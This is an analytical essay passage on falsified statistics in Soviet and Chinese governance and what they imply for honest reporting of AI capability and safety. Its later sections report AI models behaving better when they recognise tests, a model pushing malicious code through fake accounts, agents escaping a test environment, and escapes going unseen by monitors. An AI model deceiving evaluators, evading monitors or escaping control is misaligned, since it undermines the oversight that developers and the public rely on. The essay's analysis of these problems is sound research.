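Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method they used. Penalties may still have depended on these factors, because the files give the loss in rubles for only 46 cases and the share of the plan for only 29. A moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. The finding that penalties were generally lenient is much more certain, because it comes from counting the outcomes.

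Some officials who falsified reports were promoted. In September 1959 Isayev, who ran the Tyan-Shan region of Kirghizia, ordered an official to falsely credit one district with 500 tons of meat. The republic's leaders then made him interior minister. In Moldavia, a district first secretary named Volnyanskiy forced procurement workers to write receipts for meat that never arrived. He was reprimanded, then put in charge of a larger district. The Central Committee described both cases in its letter of May 1961, available in a CIA translation, and objected to how the men had been treated.

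### Why leaders tolerated false reports

Investigators caught so few managers for false reports that a reprimand was far too light to outweigh a bonus. Harrison offers several reasons why the leadership tolerated this.

Good managers were scarce. Stalin had purged many experienced officials in the Great Terror of the late 1930s, and Harrison thinks Stalin learned from this how hard they were to replace.

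It was also hard to tell a loyal manager from a crook, because both sent in the same kind of false report. Managers had to break rules to get supplies and keep production going, so nearly all of them were guilty of something. Harrison's encyclopaedia entry describes some managers who padded reports to cover up embezzlement, and others who were so incompetent that they could do nothing without breaking rules. Many more padded reports to protect the reputation of their factory or district.

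Local party and government officials also had reason to protect managers, because they shared the credit for a fulfilled plan. They made up 19 percent of the people in the party cases but only 6 percent of the defendants in the trials. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different frauds, but it suggests that superiors were seldom tried alongside the managers they had protected.

Evidence of a subordinate's fraud could also be useful to a superior. Russians called such material *kompromat*, short for "compromising evidence". A superior who held it could ruin the subordinate at any time, and some superiors preferred to promote people they could control this way. If they punished the fraud, they could no longer use it as a threat.

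Finally, the plan itself was sometimes impossible to meet. Lowering it meant admitting that the leadership had made a mistake. If nobody would do that, a false report let everyone continue without changing the plan.

Harrison infers most of these motives from how the system worked, and the party data support some better than others. If leaders mainly spared managers who were valuable or well connected, penalties should have been lighter in important industries and close to Moscow. Harrison found no such pattern in the party cases. Reasons that applied almost everywhere, such as impossible plans and universal rule-breaking, fit the results somewhat better, though a good deal of favouritism could go undetected in a sample this small.

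### Did lying do less harm than honesty at Ryazan?

Harrison extends the argument about impossible plans, claiming that Ryazan did less damage by meeting its 1959 meat target "with lies rather than meat". By the official breakdown, about 48,000 of its 150,000 tons were reassigned cattle and sales that existed only on paper. To replace them with real meat, the region's farms would have had to deliver 108,000 tons instead of 60,000. They could have done this only by slaughtering far more of the animals they needed for breeding and milk, which would have left consumers with less meat and milk in later years.

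This is right if the target was fixed and the region had to report success in 1959. But Harrison's further claim that lying was better in the long run is doubtful. The false total made even larger promises look achievable, and in 1960 Ryazan's farms slaughtered young stock to cover meat they had already reported. An honest report of a shortfall in the autumn of 1959 would have spared many of those animals. Harrison agrees that correcting the plan would have been best. Lying was the better choice only because Khrushchev had made correcting it so difficult.

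### The decree of May 1961

After the Ryazan scandal became public, the Central Committee sent its secret letter to party organisations on 19 May 1961 and issued a joint resolution with the government ordering that offenders be expelled and put on trial. On 24 May the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the country's formal legislature, made padding punishable by up to three years in prison. In July the KGB's *Order No. 0125 of the Chairman of the State Security Committee* (1961) announced measures to carry out the resolution of 19 May.

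The purge reached higher-ranking officials than the 1946 trials had. In Tajikistan, the first secretary and the head of government had overseen the reporting of 121,000 tons of nonexistent cotton over three years, with the annual figure rising from 28,700 tons to 55,600. When Moscow inquired, they set up a sham commission and reported that they were dealing with the problem. The party expelled them both. The letter names nine expelled officials, including these two, but mentions no prison sentences. Harrison notes that a few regional leaders disgraced in the wider scandal went on trial.

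Courts jailed people for padding in 1946 and 1947, although Kozlov (2025), in *Искажение информации в экономике*, writes that it was not a criminal offence before 1961. The published criminal code of Belarus had no article against it before then. The 1961 penalty was much lighter than the ten-year terms of the earlier trials, but unlike the secret decree, it was public and became a permanent part of the republics' criminal codes.

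On paper the law was easy to apply. Sveshnikov, in *Расследование дел о приписках*, a law dissertation from the late 1960s, explains that the crime was complete as soon as an official knowingly submitted a false report, whether or not it did any harm. The dissertation draws on more than 100 criminal cases from ten Russian regions, so prosecutors were using the law in the early Brezhnev years. But they had trouble with witnesses, who refused to talk or lied because their bosses were often involved. Directors typically organised the false reporting and left subordinates to carry it out. People who helped hide the fraud afterwards, without having promised beforehand, generally escaped prosecution.

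Sveshnikov also wanted a law on when superiors could change a plan. If a factory made 97 units against a plan of 100, its ministry could lower the plan to 97 in December, and the director could then report that the plan was 100 percent fulfilled. Sveshnikov regarded this as another method of padding, although no figure in the final report was false.

#### Enforcement under Brezhnev

Harrison describes the Brezhnev years as a return to "normal business", but has no data for them comparable to the earlier files. Kozlov likewise says that padding continued on a large scale with the silent consent of local leaders. A Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 said that criminal punishment was rare at every level, and that the authorities pursued minor offenders and were more lenient with important ones. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with Sveshnikov's account of who avoided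 prosecution. The major exception was the Uzbek cotton purge, which began after Brezhnev's death.

### What happened to people who reported fraud

Soviet leaders needed informants because the officials who were supposed to report a fraud were often part of it. Harrison (2009), in *Whistleblower or Troublemaker*, describes a pensioner named Nikolaenko in Denau, a cotton district in southern Uzbekistan. In the 1950s he wrote to newspapers about abuses on the local collective farm. In March 1958 the farm's managers had his orchard and vegetable plot ploughed up. The district's KGB officer then collected statements that Nikolaenko had threatened to murder local leaders, and in May the police arrested him.

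A court rejected the case twice. The prosecutor sent him to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, where the doctors found him sane and released him in December. By then his daughter had lost her job, someone had burned the family's storehouse, and the family had fled.

When an investigator finally came from Moscow in 1959, he found a fraud that Nikolaenko had not reported. In both 1956 and 1957, Denau's leaders had hidden more than 10,000 acres of cotton, which raised the reported yield per acre and won them the title of Hero of Socialist Labour. Moscow had already received anonymous letters about this fraud and passed them to the regional party committee, which passed them to the district committee, which filed them away. The only punishments on record are the dismissal of the prosecutor, a penalty for a local investigator and the demotion of one regional party secretary.

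Harrison argues that Khrushchev's leadership needed people like Nikolaenko more than Stalin had, because it no longer used mass terror to control distant officials. In Denau even the KGB officer had sided with the local leaders against Moscow.

#### Seventy cases from the press

In *Whistleblowers, Managers and the State*, Nicholas Lampert studied what usually happened to such people, using 70 stories published in the national press, mainly *Pravda*, between 1979 and 1983. The stories concern abuse of office in general, not only plan fraud.

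| 80 people accused of wrongdoing | | 66 people who complained | |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16 | No adverse consequences | 23 |
| Reprimanded | 31 | Dismissed for good | 9 |
| Transferred | 5 | Dismissed, then reinstated | 14 |
| Discharged | 16 | Reinstated, then dismissed again | 3 |
| Fined | 3 | Lesser penalty | 13 |
| Expelled from the party | 7 | Left voluntarily | 4 |
| Convicted in court | 2 | | |

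The complainants were more likely to be dismissed than the people they accused. At least 26 of the 66 complainants (39 percent) lost their jobs for a time. Even if everyone who was expelled or convicted was also dismissed, the figure for the accused would be 25 of 80 (31 percent).

These complaints were unusually successful, since a national newspaper had taken them up. Most accused officials never faced that kind of publicity and probably got off more lightly. It is harder to judge which way the sample is biased on how complainants fared. Newspapers may have favoured stories about people who had suffered, but those people also had a newspaper's powerful support, which other complainants lacked.

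Lampert's explanation, as Harrison summarises it, is that too many people gained from the abuse. A critic of padding, for example, threatened everyone's bonuses. Local party leaders took the director's side to protect their connections and the region's good name. Colleagues could also object on principle to informing. Lampert invents a speaker who calls whistleblowers "the totalitarians of the piece" because they spy for an intrusive state.

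#### Did reprisals stop the warnings?

In its 1961 letter, the Central Committee admitted that officials had ignored many warnings and punished some of the people who sent them. It ordered party bodies to stop the "shameful practice" of forwarding complaints to the people they were about. Lampert's cases suggest that critics were hardly any safer 20 years later.

Yet people kept writing letters. The government newspaper *Izvestiia* received about 47,000 in 1955 and 211,000 in 1960. In 1975 the Central Committee and the three biggest Moscow dailies together received more than 7,000 on an average working day. *Political communications in the USSR*, a study of these letters, found that their number had grown significantly since the 1950s and that general and constructive proposals were replacing personal grievances, though less so at the local level.

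Reprisals therefore did not stop the public from writing, but they probably made the letters less useful for finding fraud. An accountant who reported false receipts risked losing a job and a bonus, while suggesting better bus services was safe. People who did report fraud had good reason to write anonymously, which made it easier for local officials to file their letters without acting on them. It is not known how many warnings about false reports went unwritten. Moscow also received thousands of letters a day and would have struggled to pick out the few from people who had seen the accounts.

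## China's campaigns against statistical fraud

The Soviet leadership fought false reports mainly with bursts of punishment and left the same officials in charge of the figures. China's leadership has also punished officials, mostly through party and administrative discipline rather than prison. Since 2017 it has also added permanent rules and moved some of the measurement from local governments to the central government.

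### From the 2017 rules to the 2024 law

Regulations that took effect in August 2017 required every local government to specify who was responsible for preventing statistical fraud. In September, the National Bureau of Statistics issued rules on punishing offenders, which grade the seriousness of fraud by comparing the false figure with the one officials should have reported. The rules treat leaders who order others to falsify a figure more harshly than leaders who falsify it themselves.

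| Size of the error | Leader alters the data | Leader orders others to do it | Leader should have noticed but did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | Ordinary | Fairly serious | Not listed |
| 30–60% | Fairly serious | Serious | Adverse consequences |
| 60–90% | Serious | Serious | Serious consequences |
| 90% or more | Serious | Serious | Especially serious consequences |

These bands are very wide for a growth figure. If a county's economy grows 5 percent and its leaders report 7, they overstate its output by only 1.9 percent. They could add two points to growth every year for 13 years before the total error reached 30 percent. The rules do allow a harsher penalty when a small percentage error seriously distorts the figures for a whole region.

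Statistics offices can only recommend a punishment. The party's discipline and personnel departments decide, and must report back within six months, or a year at most. City and county statistics offices handle the less serious cases in their own areas, although local governments fund these offices. The rules offer lighter treatment to anyone who kept a record of a leader's interference or can prove they resisted it, which gives subordinates a reason to save evidence.

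The national bureau took charge of calculating provincial GDP from 2019. Suppose two provinces each produce 100 but one reports 110. Under the old system, the provincial figures would add up to 210 while the bureau's own national estimate might be 200, and anyone could see the gap. Central calculation stops a provincial office from adding the extra 10 at the last step. But if officials tell factories to add it to their online returns, the bureau may count it in both the provincial and national totals, leaving no gap to reveal the inflation.

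The bureau also checks whether local leaders obey the statistics law. In 2024 it inspected seven provinces and three central government departments, and checked whether places it had inspected in 2023 had corrected their problems, according to China Information News (2025), the bureau's newspaper. The party's inspectors spent three months of 2024 examining the bureau.

In December 2023 the party listed statistical fraud as a breach of discipline for the first time. Zuo reports in *China claims ‘biggest corruption in statistical sphere’ amid fake data crackdown* that penalties range from a warning to expulsion, and apply both to people who fake data and to those who neglect to supervise them. A county party secretary has more to fear from the party's roving inspection teams than from the county statistics office. Xu, an official in the bureau's enforcement department, notes that from February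 2024 these teams also had to check whether local leaders had fixed the problems that statisticians found.

The revised Statistics Law followed in September 2024. Xinhua reported that the revision added three articles and amended 21. The law forbids leaders to hint at the figures they want, bans reprisals against people who refuse to falsify data, and makes preventing fraud part of a leader's legal duties. Shi Hong, an official of the legislature, told the *People's Daily* that the revision was urgent because fraud had continued despite repeated bans.

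Some places now punish lying with the same veto that once gave officials a reason to lie. During 2025, the party's personnel department in Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang, asked the statistics office whether 56 people had a record of fraud that should block them, according to the Third Division Tumxuk Statistics Bureau's *第三师图木舒克市统计局2025年度法治政府建设工作报告*.

### Counting the cases

The authorities have announced many individual cases, but the units they report vary too much to form a yearly series. The statistics bureau's account of its 2024 inspections gives no total for cases or for officials punished. The 2018 and 2019 entries below come from Caixin and Xinhua's *China pledges zero tolerance for data fraud* (2019), and the 2022 entries come from Malay Mail (2022).

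| Year announced | What the authorities reported |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Seriously exaggerated figures at about 200 firms in five provincial-level regions |
| 2019 | Official interference with firms' reports in two Yunnan counties, Luxi and Jianshui |
| 2022 | Penalties for 45 officials over false data in Xingtai, Hebei, and for 38 officials in Henan |
| 2025 | A major case in Qujing, Yunnan, and a nationwide re-check of earlier clean-ups |
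| 2026 | Three cases in June and three in November |

The violations announced in 2022 dated from 2020 and 2021, and the penalties included demotion and dismissal. The most senior official named in the bureau's account of its recent work is Sun Shutao, former party secretary of Weihai, a city in Shandong. State television publicised his case.

A rise in reported cases would not show that fraud was increasing. If officials commit 1,000 frauds and inspectors catch 5 percent, the inspectors report 50 cases. If fraud then halves but inspectors catch 20 percent, they report 100. The leadership also chooses which cases to publish, and may choose them to suit its current campaign.

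Repeated cases in one place are somewhat more informative. Qujing includes Luliang, the county whose firms inflated their output for 2012. Exposing that fraud evidently did not end fraud in the area, although inspectors may simply return to places where they have found it before. According to China Information News (2025), the party committee of Fujian's statistics bureau said in discussing the Qujing case that the conditions for fraud persisted stubbornly.

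Local officials are just as frank about the problem. Nan'an District in Chongqing named its 2024 clean-up a drive against "statistical fraud that repeated bans have failed to eradicate". The district statistics bureau's *重庆市南岸区统计局关于2024年度法治政府建设情况的报告* lists 13 study sessions, three warning sessions with a total attendance of just over 90, and more than 50 model cases. Study sessions are easy to count, but an office can hold many of them without making its figures more accurate.

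### The measures of 2026

From February to July 2026, the party ran a campaign to teach leaders at county level and above a "correct view of political performance". *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (Chen, 2026) reports that analysts saw it as a move away from growth at any cost. Much of the campaign concerned waste rather than false reporting. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes a cautionary example from the party journal *Qiushi*, in which a county with annual revenue of 300 to 400 million yuan borrowed more than 700 million for an industrial park that lost heavily. Accurate statistics would not have prevented this kind of distorted effort.

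Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, reported that in June the campaign's organisers and the party's discipline commission publicised three cases of falsified achievements, including Nanning's circulating land fees. But the cases that investigators published in November show that fraud continued throughout the campaign. Suning county was still inventing outside investment projects in August, and Qing county's online sales were still inflated.

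The third November case involved the Heilongjiang branch of China Post, a state-owned company. The branch set excessive revenue targets and ranked its local offices monthly or even daily. The offices gave customers discounts on international mail, disguised as "agency fees", but recorded the full price. If a parcel cost 100 yuan and the customer got 20 back, the office still reported 100 yuan of revenue. According to Xinhua, this added 87.72 million yuan to reported revenue between 2024 and August 2026. The offices also relabelled more than 19 million yuan of merchandise sales as express-delivery revenue.

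In September the bureau published its plan for 2026 to 2030, in which, according to Xinhua's summary, it promises tougher action against inflated or concealed figures and refusals to report. Under the plan, the bureau will map large livestock farms and base its survey of grain-growing areas on remote sensing. It also wants to record business activity where it takes place, which should reduce double counting when a company is registered in one place and has its factory in another.

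The bureau's Jiangsu survey office monitors crops with satellites, drones and AI, and compares data from different departments to find anomalies (Gao, 2026). In Gansu, four teams inspected 16 city and county statistics offices for corrections that existed only on paper, according to China Information News (2026).

New rules on dishonest firms took effect on 1 December 2026. The authorities now publish the names of serious offenders for one to three years, up from a fixed one year, and a firm must wait a year instead of six months before applying to clear its record. Xinhua reported that a lawsuit does not suspend the listing. The longer period follows a general government scheme for repairing credit records, according to Yicai. It is therefore weak evidence that the authorities have become stricter about statistical fraud in particular.

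The rules could help a retailer in a place like Qing county refuse to file a false return, because it can now tell officials that doing so might bring it three years of bad publicity. But a firm that needs those officials' goodwill may still comply, and it will then suffer the consequences of a false return that the officials ordered.

### Does fraud move to the new targets?

Giving growth less weight reduces the reward for lying about it. After Gong'an county cut the economy's weight in township scores from 60 to 42 percent, a township that exaggerated enough to raise its economic marks from half to full could gain 21 points instead of 30. But the county moved the other 18 points to different items, so the total reward for falsification falls only if those items are harder to fake.

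Party-building gained most of those points, and part of its score depended on what inspectors saw themselves. The recent fraud cases involve figures that officials or companies reported themselves, on investment from other provinces, online sales and cleared debts. Spending targets can also weaken checks. In September 2025 a district of Baotou that was behind on its payment schedule released 22 million yuan of bond money for gas pipes that companies had already laid, without examining the contractor's forged paperwork.

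These cases show that officials falsify figures for new targets, but not that they do so in place of falsifying GDP. To show that, researchers would need to find that exaggeration of GDP growth fell in the same places where false reporting on other targets rose. The closest evidence is that mayors reported higher GDP when their birth figures faced an audit, and that may have an innocent explanation. With automatic air monitors, officials replaced some of their lying with distorted effort, not with lies about something else.

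The plan for 2026 to 2030 creates more figures of both kinds. Satellites can check a claim about grain fields. Companies' quarterly research spending, the value of their data and the "ecological product value" of a province's forests and rivers are harder to check. Statisticians have to estimate ecological product value because nobody buys most of it. If promotions come to depend on these estimates, officials could improve their results by choosing generous assumptions, as Soviet institutes did with their calculated savings. Carbon figures fall in between, because utilities have records of the electricity and gas they sell, but a factory's own coal use is easier to hide.

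### Does Beijing want the true figures?

One reading of these campaigns is that the central leadership wants accurate data and is slowly taking measurement away from the officials whose performance the data measure. Direct reporting by firms, automatic air monitors, central GDP calculation and satellite crop surveys all fit this reading. The leadership also has a practical reason to want accurate data. According to Malay Mail (2024), the bureau said in January 2024 that fraud obstructs and even misleads economic policy. Liaoning's inflated revenue had distorted Beijing's transfers to the province.

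The other reading is that Beijing punishes local lies while protecting the national figures its own reputation depends on. The offenders in the cases above are all local governments, firms or local branches, and none of the cases concerns the national growth rate. Inspectors send their findings to a province only after the party leadership and the cabinet have approved them. The amendments passed by the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2024) added a clause placing statistical work under the party's leadership. According to Rhodium Group, censors have also silenced economists who doubted the official growth figures.

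After the party's inspectors raised the gap between official figures and people's own experience, China Information News reports, the bureau responded with more press conferences, popular explanations of statistics, an AI presenter and closer guidance of other departments' surveys. With most of these measures, the bureau treats public disbelief as a misunderstanding of the figures. That may be partly right, since an average can rise while many families get poorer, but independent access to the underlying data would do more to settle the question.

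Even if the second reading is right, the bureau does not always report success. It reported growth of 3 percent for 2022, when the target was about 5.5 percent, though Rhodium thinks even 3 percent was too high.

Each reading seems to explain a different part of the evidence. Beijing gains from knowing which mayors are lying, and it has spent years building ways to find out. It gains much less from publishing a volatile national growth rate, and the smoothness of the published rate is still the best reason to distrust it. But catching false local reports and smoothing the national figure are conflicting aims. If China's leaders have no secret set of accurate national accounts, as Rhodium believes, then smoothing the public figure leaves them without an accurate one too.

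## What this implies for reports on AI capability and safety

Chinese officials now have targets for artificial intelligence as well as for growth and revenue, and those who fall short have a reason to exaggerate. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and above 90 percent by 2030.

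A researcher who finds that a new model is dangerous may be tempted to soften the finding or leave it out, because an honest report could delay a release or end a career. Such omissions are hard for outsiders to catch, as were the deaths that officials hid to stay under China's death ceilings.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Soviet and Chinese officials falsified figures they were judged on | Documented in court, party and audit records |
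| Chinese computing centres stood idle after local governments rushed to build them | Documented |
| A Chinese scientist faked a state-funded chip | Documented |
| AI companies published their best test scores and withheld others | Documented |
| Chinese officials have inflated AI adoption figures | Suspected, with no publicly exposed case |
| AI developers or officials suppress safety findings to protect a release or a career | Inferred from incentives; one disputed set of dismissals |
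| A government has falsified an AI safety milestone | No known case |

The economic cases are evidence of how people respond to targets, but they don't show that any government has lied about AI safety. No such case is known, which is only mildly reassuring because a successful lie would not appear in the record.

### Adoption targets and idle computing centres

The plan does not define the penetration rate, and USSC's *Intelligent everything*, an analysis from a Sydney research centre, found no guidance on how officials will measure it. Suppose a city has 100 companies. Eighty have bought laptops with an AI chip, 50 have staff who have tried a chatbot, 20 use one every week, and five have changed how they work. The city can report anything from 5 to 80 percent without inventing a number. Its leaders will probably prefer 80, much as Soviet institutes preferred to compare a new product with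 an old and expensive one.

China's national figures on AI use already vary widely. In May 2026 the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, reported that 440 million people, about 31 percent of the population, used AI apps each month, and that 93 percent of Chinese workplace survey respondents used AI tools. Both numbers may be accurate, but neither measures the penetration of devices and agents. The Wire China points out that internet companies build AI into their existing platforms, so user counts may include people who never sought it out. Counts can also miss people who use adapted versions of free, downloadable models.

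*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 local governments had deployed technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek by March 2025, two months after it released its reasoning model. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) suggested that many such uses might exist mainly to satisfy government performance indicators. *AI+”不是简单做加法* (刘, 2026), published in China's official science newspaper in June 2026, criticized "AI for AI's sake" and cited tools that gave students wrong information about university applications. China's internet regulator has also warned government agencies against adopting models indiscriminately, in a guide that CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. These examples suggest distorted effort more than false reporting.

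The computing centres are a better-documented example. ASPI's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract data centres and raise regional GDP. China's computing power reached 268 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second), well above the goal of 200. But some centres in western China ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, when the policy called for more than 60 percent. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* cites reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused.

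Xi Jinping asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power, and the central government barred new large data centres in cities whose existing ones ran below 50 percent of capacity. It is also planning a network to sell the surplus computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. The new five-year plan is also meant to stop local officials from wasting money on ill-considered centres, according to Schaefer's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

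A utilisation target could itself lead to false reports, although none has come to light. A centre running at 25 percent could set another 35 percent of its machines to pointless calculations and report 60 percent. Its electricity use would match that figure. An auditor could detect the deception only by checking who had paid for the computing and what they had received.

### A faked chip and a copied model

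China's best-known faked technological milestone is the Hanxin chip. In February 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, unveiled it as a home-grown digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound and images. A panel of experts endorsed it, and Chen received more than 100 million yuan in public research funding. In January 2006 an anonymous accuser wrote online that Chen had bought Motorola chips and paid workers to sand off the markings and add the Hanxin name. An official investigation found that Chen had committed fraud, and the university dismissed him in May.

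The Hanxin case shows that a false milestone can survive expert review for three years when the people funding and praising a project also want it to succeed. As in many of the Soviet cases, it took an informant to expose the lie. Hanxin was not an AI chip, though, and Chen lied about a capability rather than safety.

A comparable deception in AI lasted only days. In May 2024 a small American team that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Users showed that it was largely a copy of MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. It could even read characters from ancient bamboo strips, which the Chinese team had used as training data but had not published, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Two of the Americans apologised and withdrew the model. Anyone could download and compare the two models, whereas few people could have opened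 up a Hanxin chip.

### Publishing only the best score

AI companies can also exaggerate without reporting a false number. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few favoured companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

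In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The best of ten random scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so a standard deviation of 65 points would produce this gain. Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the real leaderboard and found that extra submissions helped even when the models were identical or nearly so. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and denied treating smaller developers unfairly. Publishing only the highest score can mislead even if every score is accurate. Chinese officials similarly selected favorable data when they discarded the worst hours of air-quality readings.

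As late as October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) used this criticism to argue that such leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users, not how well models handle long and consequential tasks.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai gave a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family the first 60 percent of each question from a public test. The model completed more than half of the questions word for word. It could not do this with questions published after its release, so it had probably seen the older test in training. Such exposure inflates a score, and it could have happened unintentionally because copies of the questions were all over the internet.

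### Who can stop a safety finding

In a Western AI lab, employees usually run the safety tests and write up the results, and executives decide whether to release the model. The company also chooses much of what outsiders see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has sections on redaction, on governance and review, and on an assessment of the report by Claude, the company's own model.

Companies sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the models, so the admission hurt the company less than cancelling the launch would have.

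OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The warning reached people who could stop the release, and they did. This is good evidence that OpenAI can act on bad news, but it doesn't show how often other warnings failed, because the public rarely hears about those.

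Less than two weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and claimed that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

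The researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. METR was investigating an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak considered talking to METR part of his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

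The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can enforce confidentiality rules for good reasons or to punish a critic. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with outside investigators, as the three researchers fear.

Much less is publicly known about how a warning would be passed on in China. Most leading Chinese models come from companies, which assess their own public services and file the results with the internet regulator. The regulator's requirements focus heavily on prohibited content. In a state-funded project, an institute typically writes the report, an expert panel reviews it and the funding ministry accepts it. A safety finding could stall at any of these stages if everyone expects credit for success. A local government that had promised its superiors a leading AI company might also try to suppress the finding, as Ryazan's leaders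 suppressed complaints about their meat. These are inferences from other sectors, since no suppressed Chinese finding of this kind is publicly known. Chinese newspapers, however, clearly have much less freedom to publish an account like that of the three dismissed researchers.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

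The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If an honest report would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales, this fine would not deter it from lying even if it were certain to be caught, though lawsuits and lost customers might.

SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but does not list private evaluators such as METR. An employee in Korbak's position would therefore struggle to rely on this law, whatever the truth about his case. The employee must also be reporting either a breach of the law itself or a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

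The European Union has stronger financial penalties. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for violations, including giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's whistleblower rules now also cover breaches of the act.

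Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators must report more serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours, depending on who they are, and face heavier penalties if they conceal an incident. The rules cover attacks, data leaks and system failures, so they would probably not apply to a laboratory's discovery that its model deceives testers, at least until the deception caused an incident. The revised Statistics Law's ban on reprisals could help an official under pressure to inflate an adoption rate, but probably not an engineer with an alarming test result. In August 2026, China's cabinet was still only planning a comprehensive AI law, according to the Chinese outlet Lightning News.

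Outside testing can fill some of these gaps. METR's tests supported Anthropic's judgement that the September models posed a low risk of speeding up AI research dangerously. But outside testers usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Firms that ran air monitors for Chinese cities could become dependent in a similar way, because the cities gave them extra contracts.

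### When the model recognises the test

A developer can report every result honestly and still be wrong, because some models may behave better when they suspect a test. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model believed it or acted on it. Anthropic's own audit looked only for cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, and found it in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated how this changed the model's behaviour.

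The effect could be large. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking the testers see | Rule-breaking in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 43% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 96% | 1.4% | 10% |

In the last row, a truthful report understates the problem by a factor of seven. Running the same test a thousand more times would make the result more precise but would not correct the understatement.

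In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were not real. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, since a model may pass because it knows it is being tested.

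Monitoring a model in use could catch what tests miss, but a company can't report an incident that its monitors don't detect, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that monitoring is getting harder. In the paper's most weakly protected simulated environment, 45 percent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The figure does not predict how often models escape in practice, because the developer had switched off the model's safeguards for the test and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of runs.

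### Would authoritarian states learn of dangers later?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that AI could make dictators more misinformed. Officials manipulate data that affect their careers, and a system trained on those data learns the distortions. People harmed by a bad algorithm can protest in a democracy, but an authoritarian government has fewer critics to correct it, so its errors can compound. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

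Farrell also describes a test of a similar idea. The political scientist Eddie Yang applied a Chinese company's censorship model to 10 million social media posts. Because users censored themselves, their posts were poor training data for spotting dissent. Adding more of them barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the model significantly.

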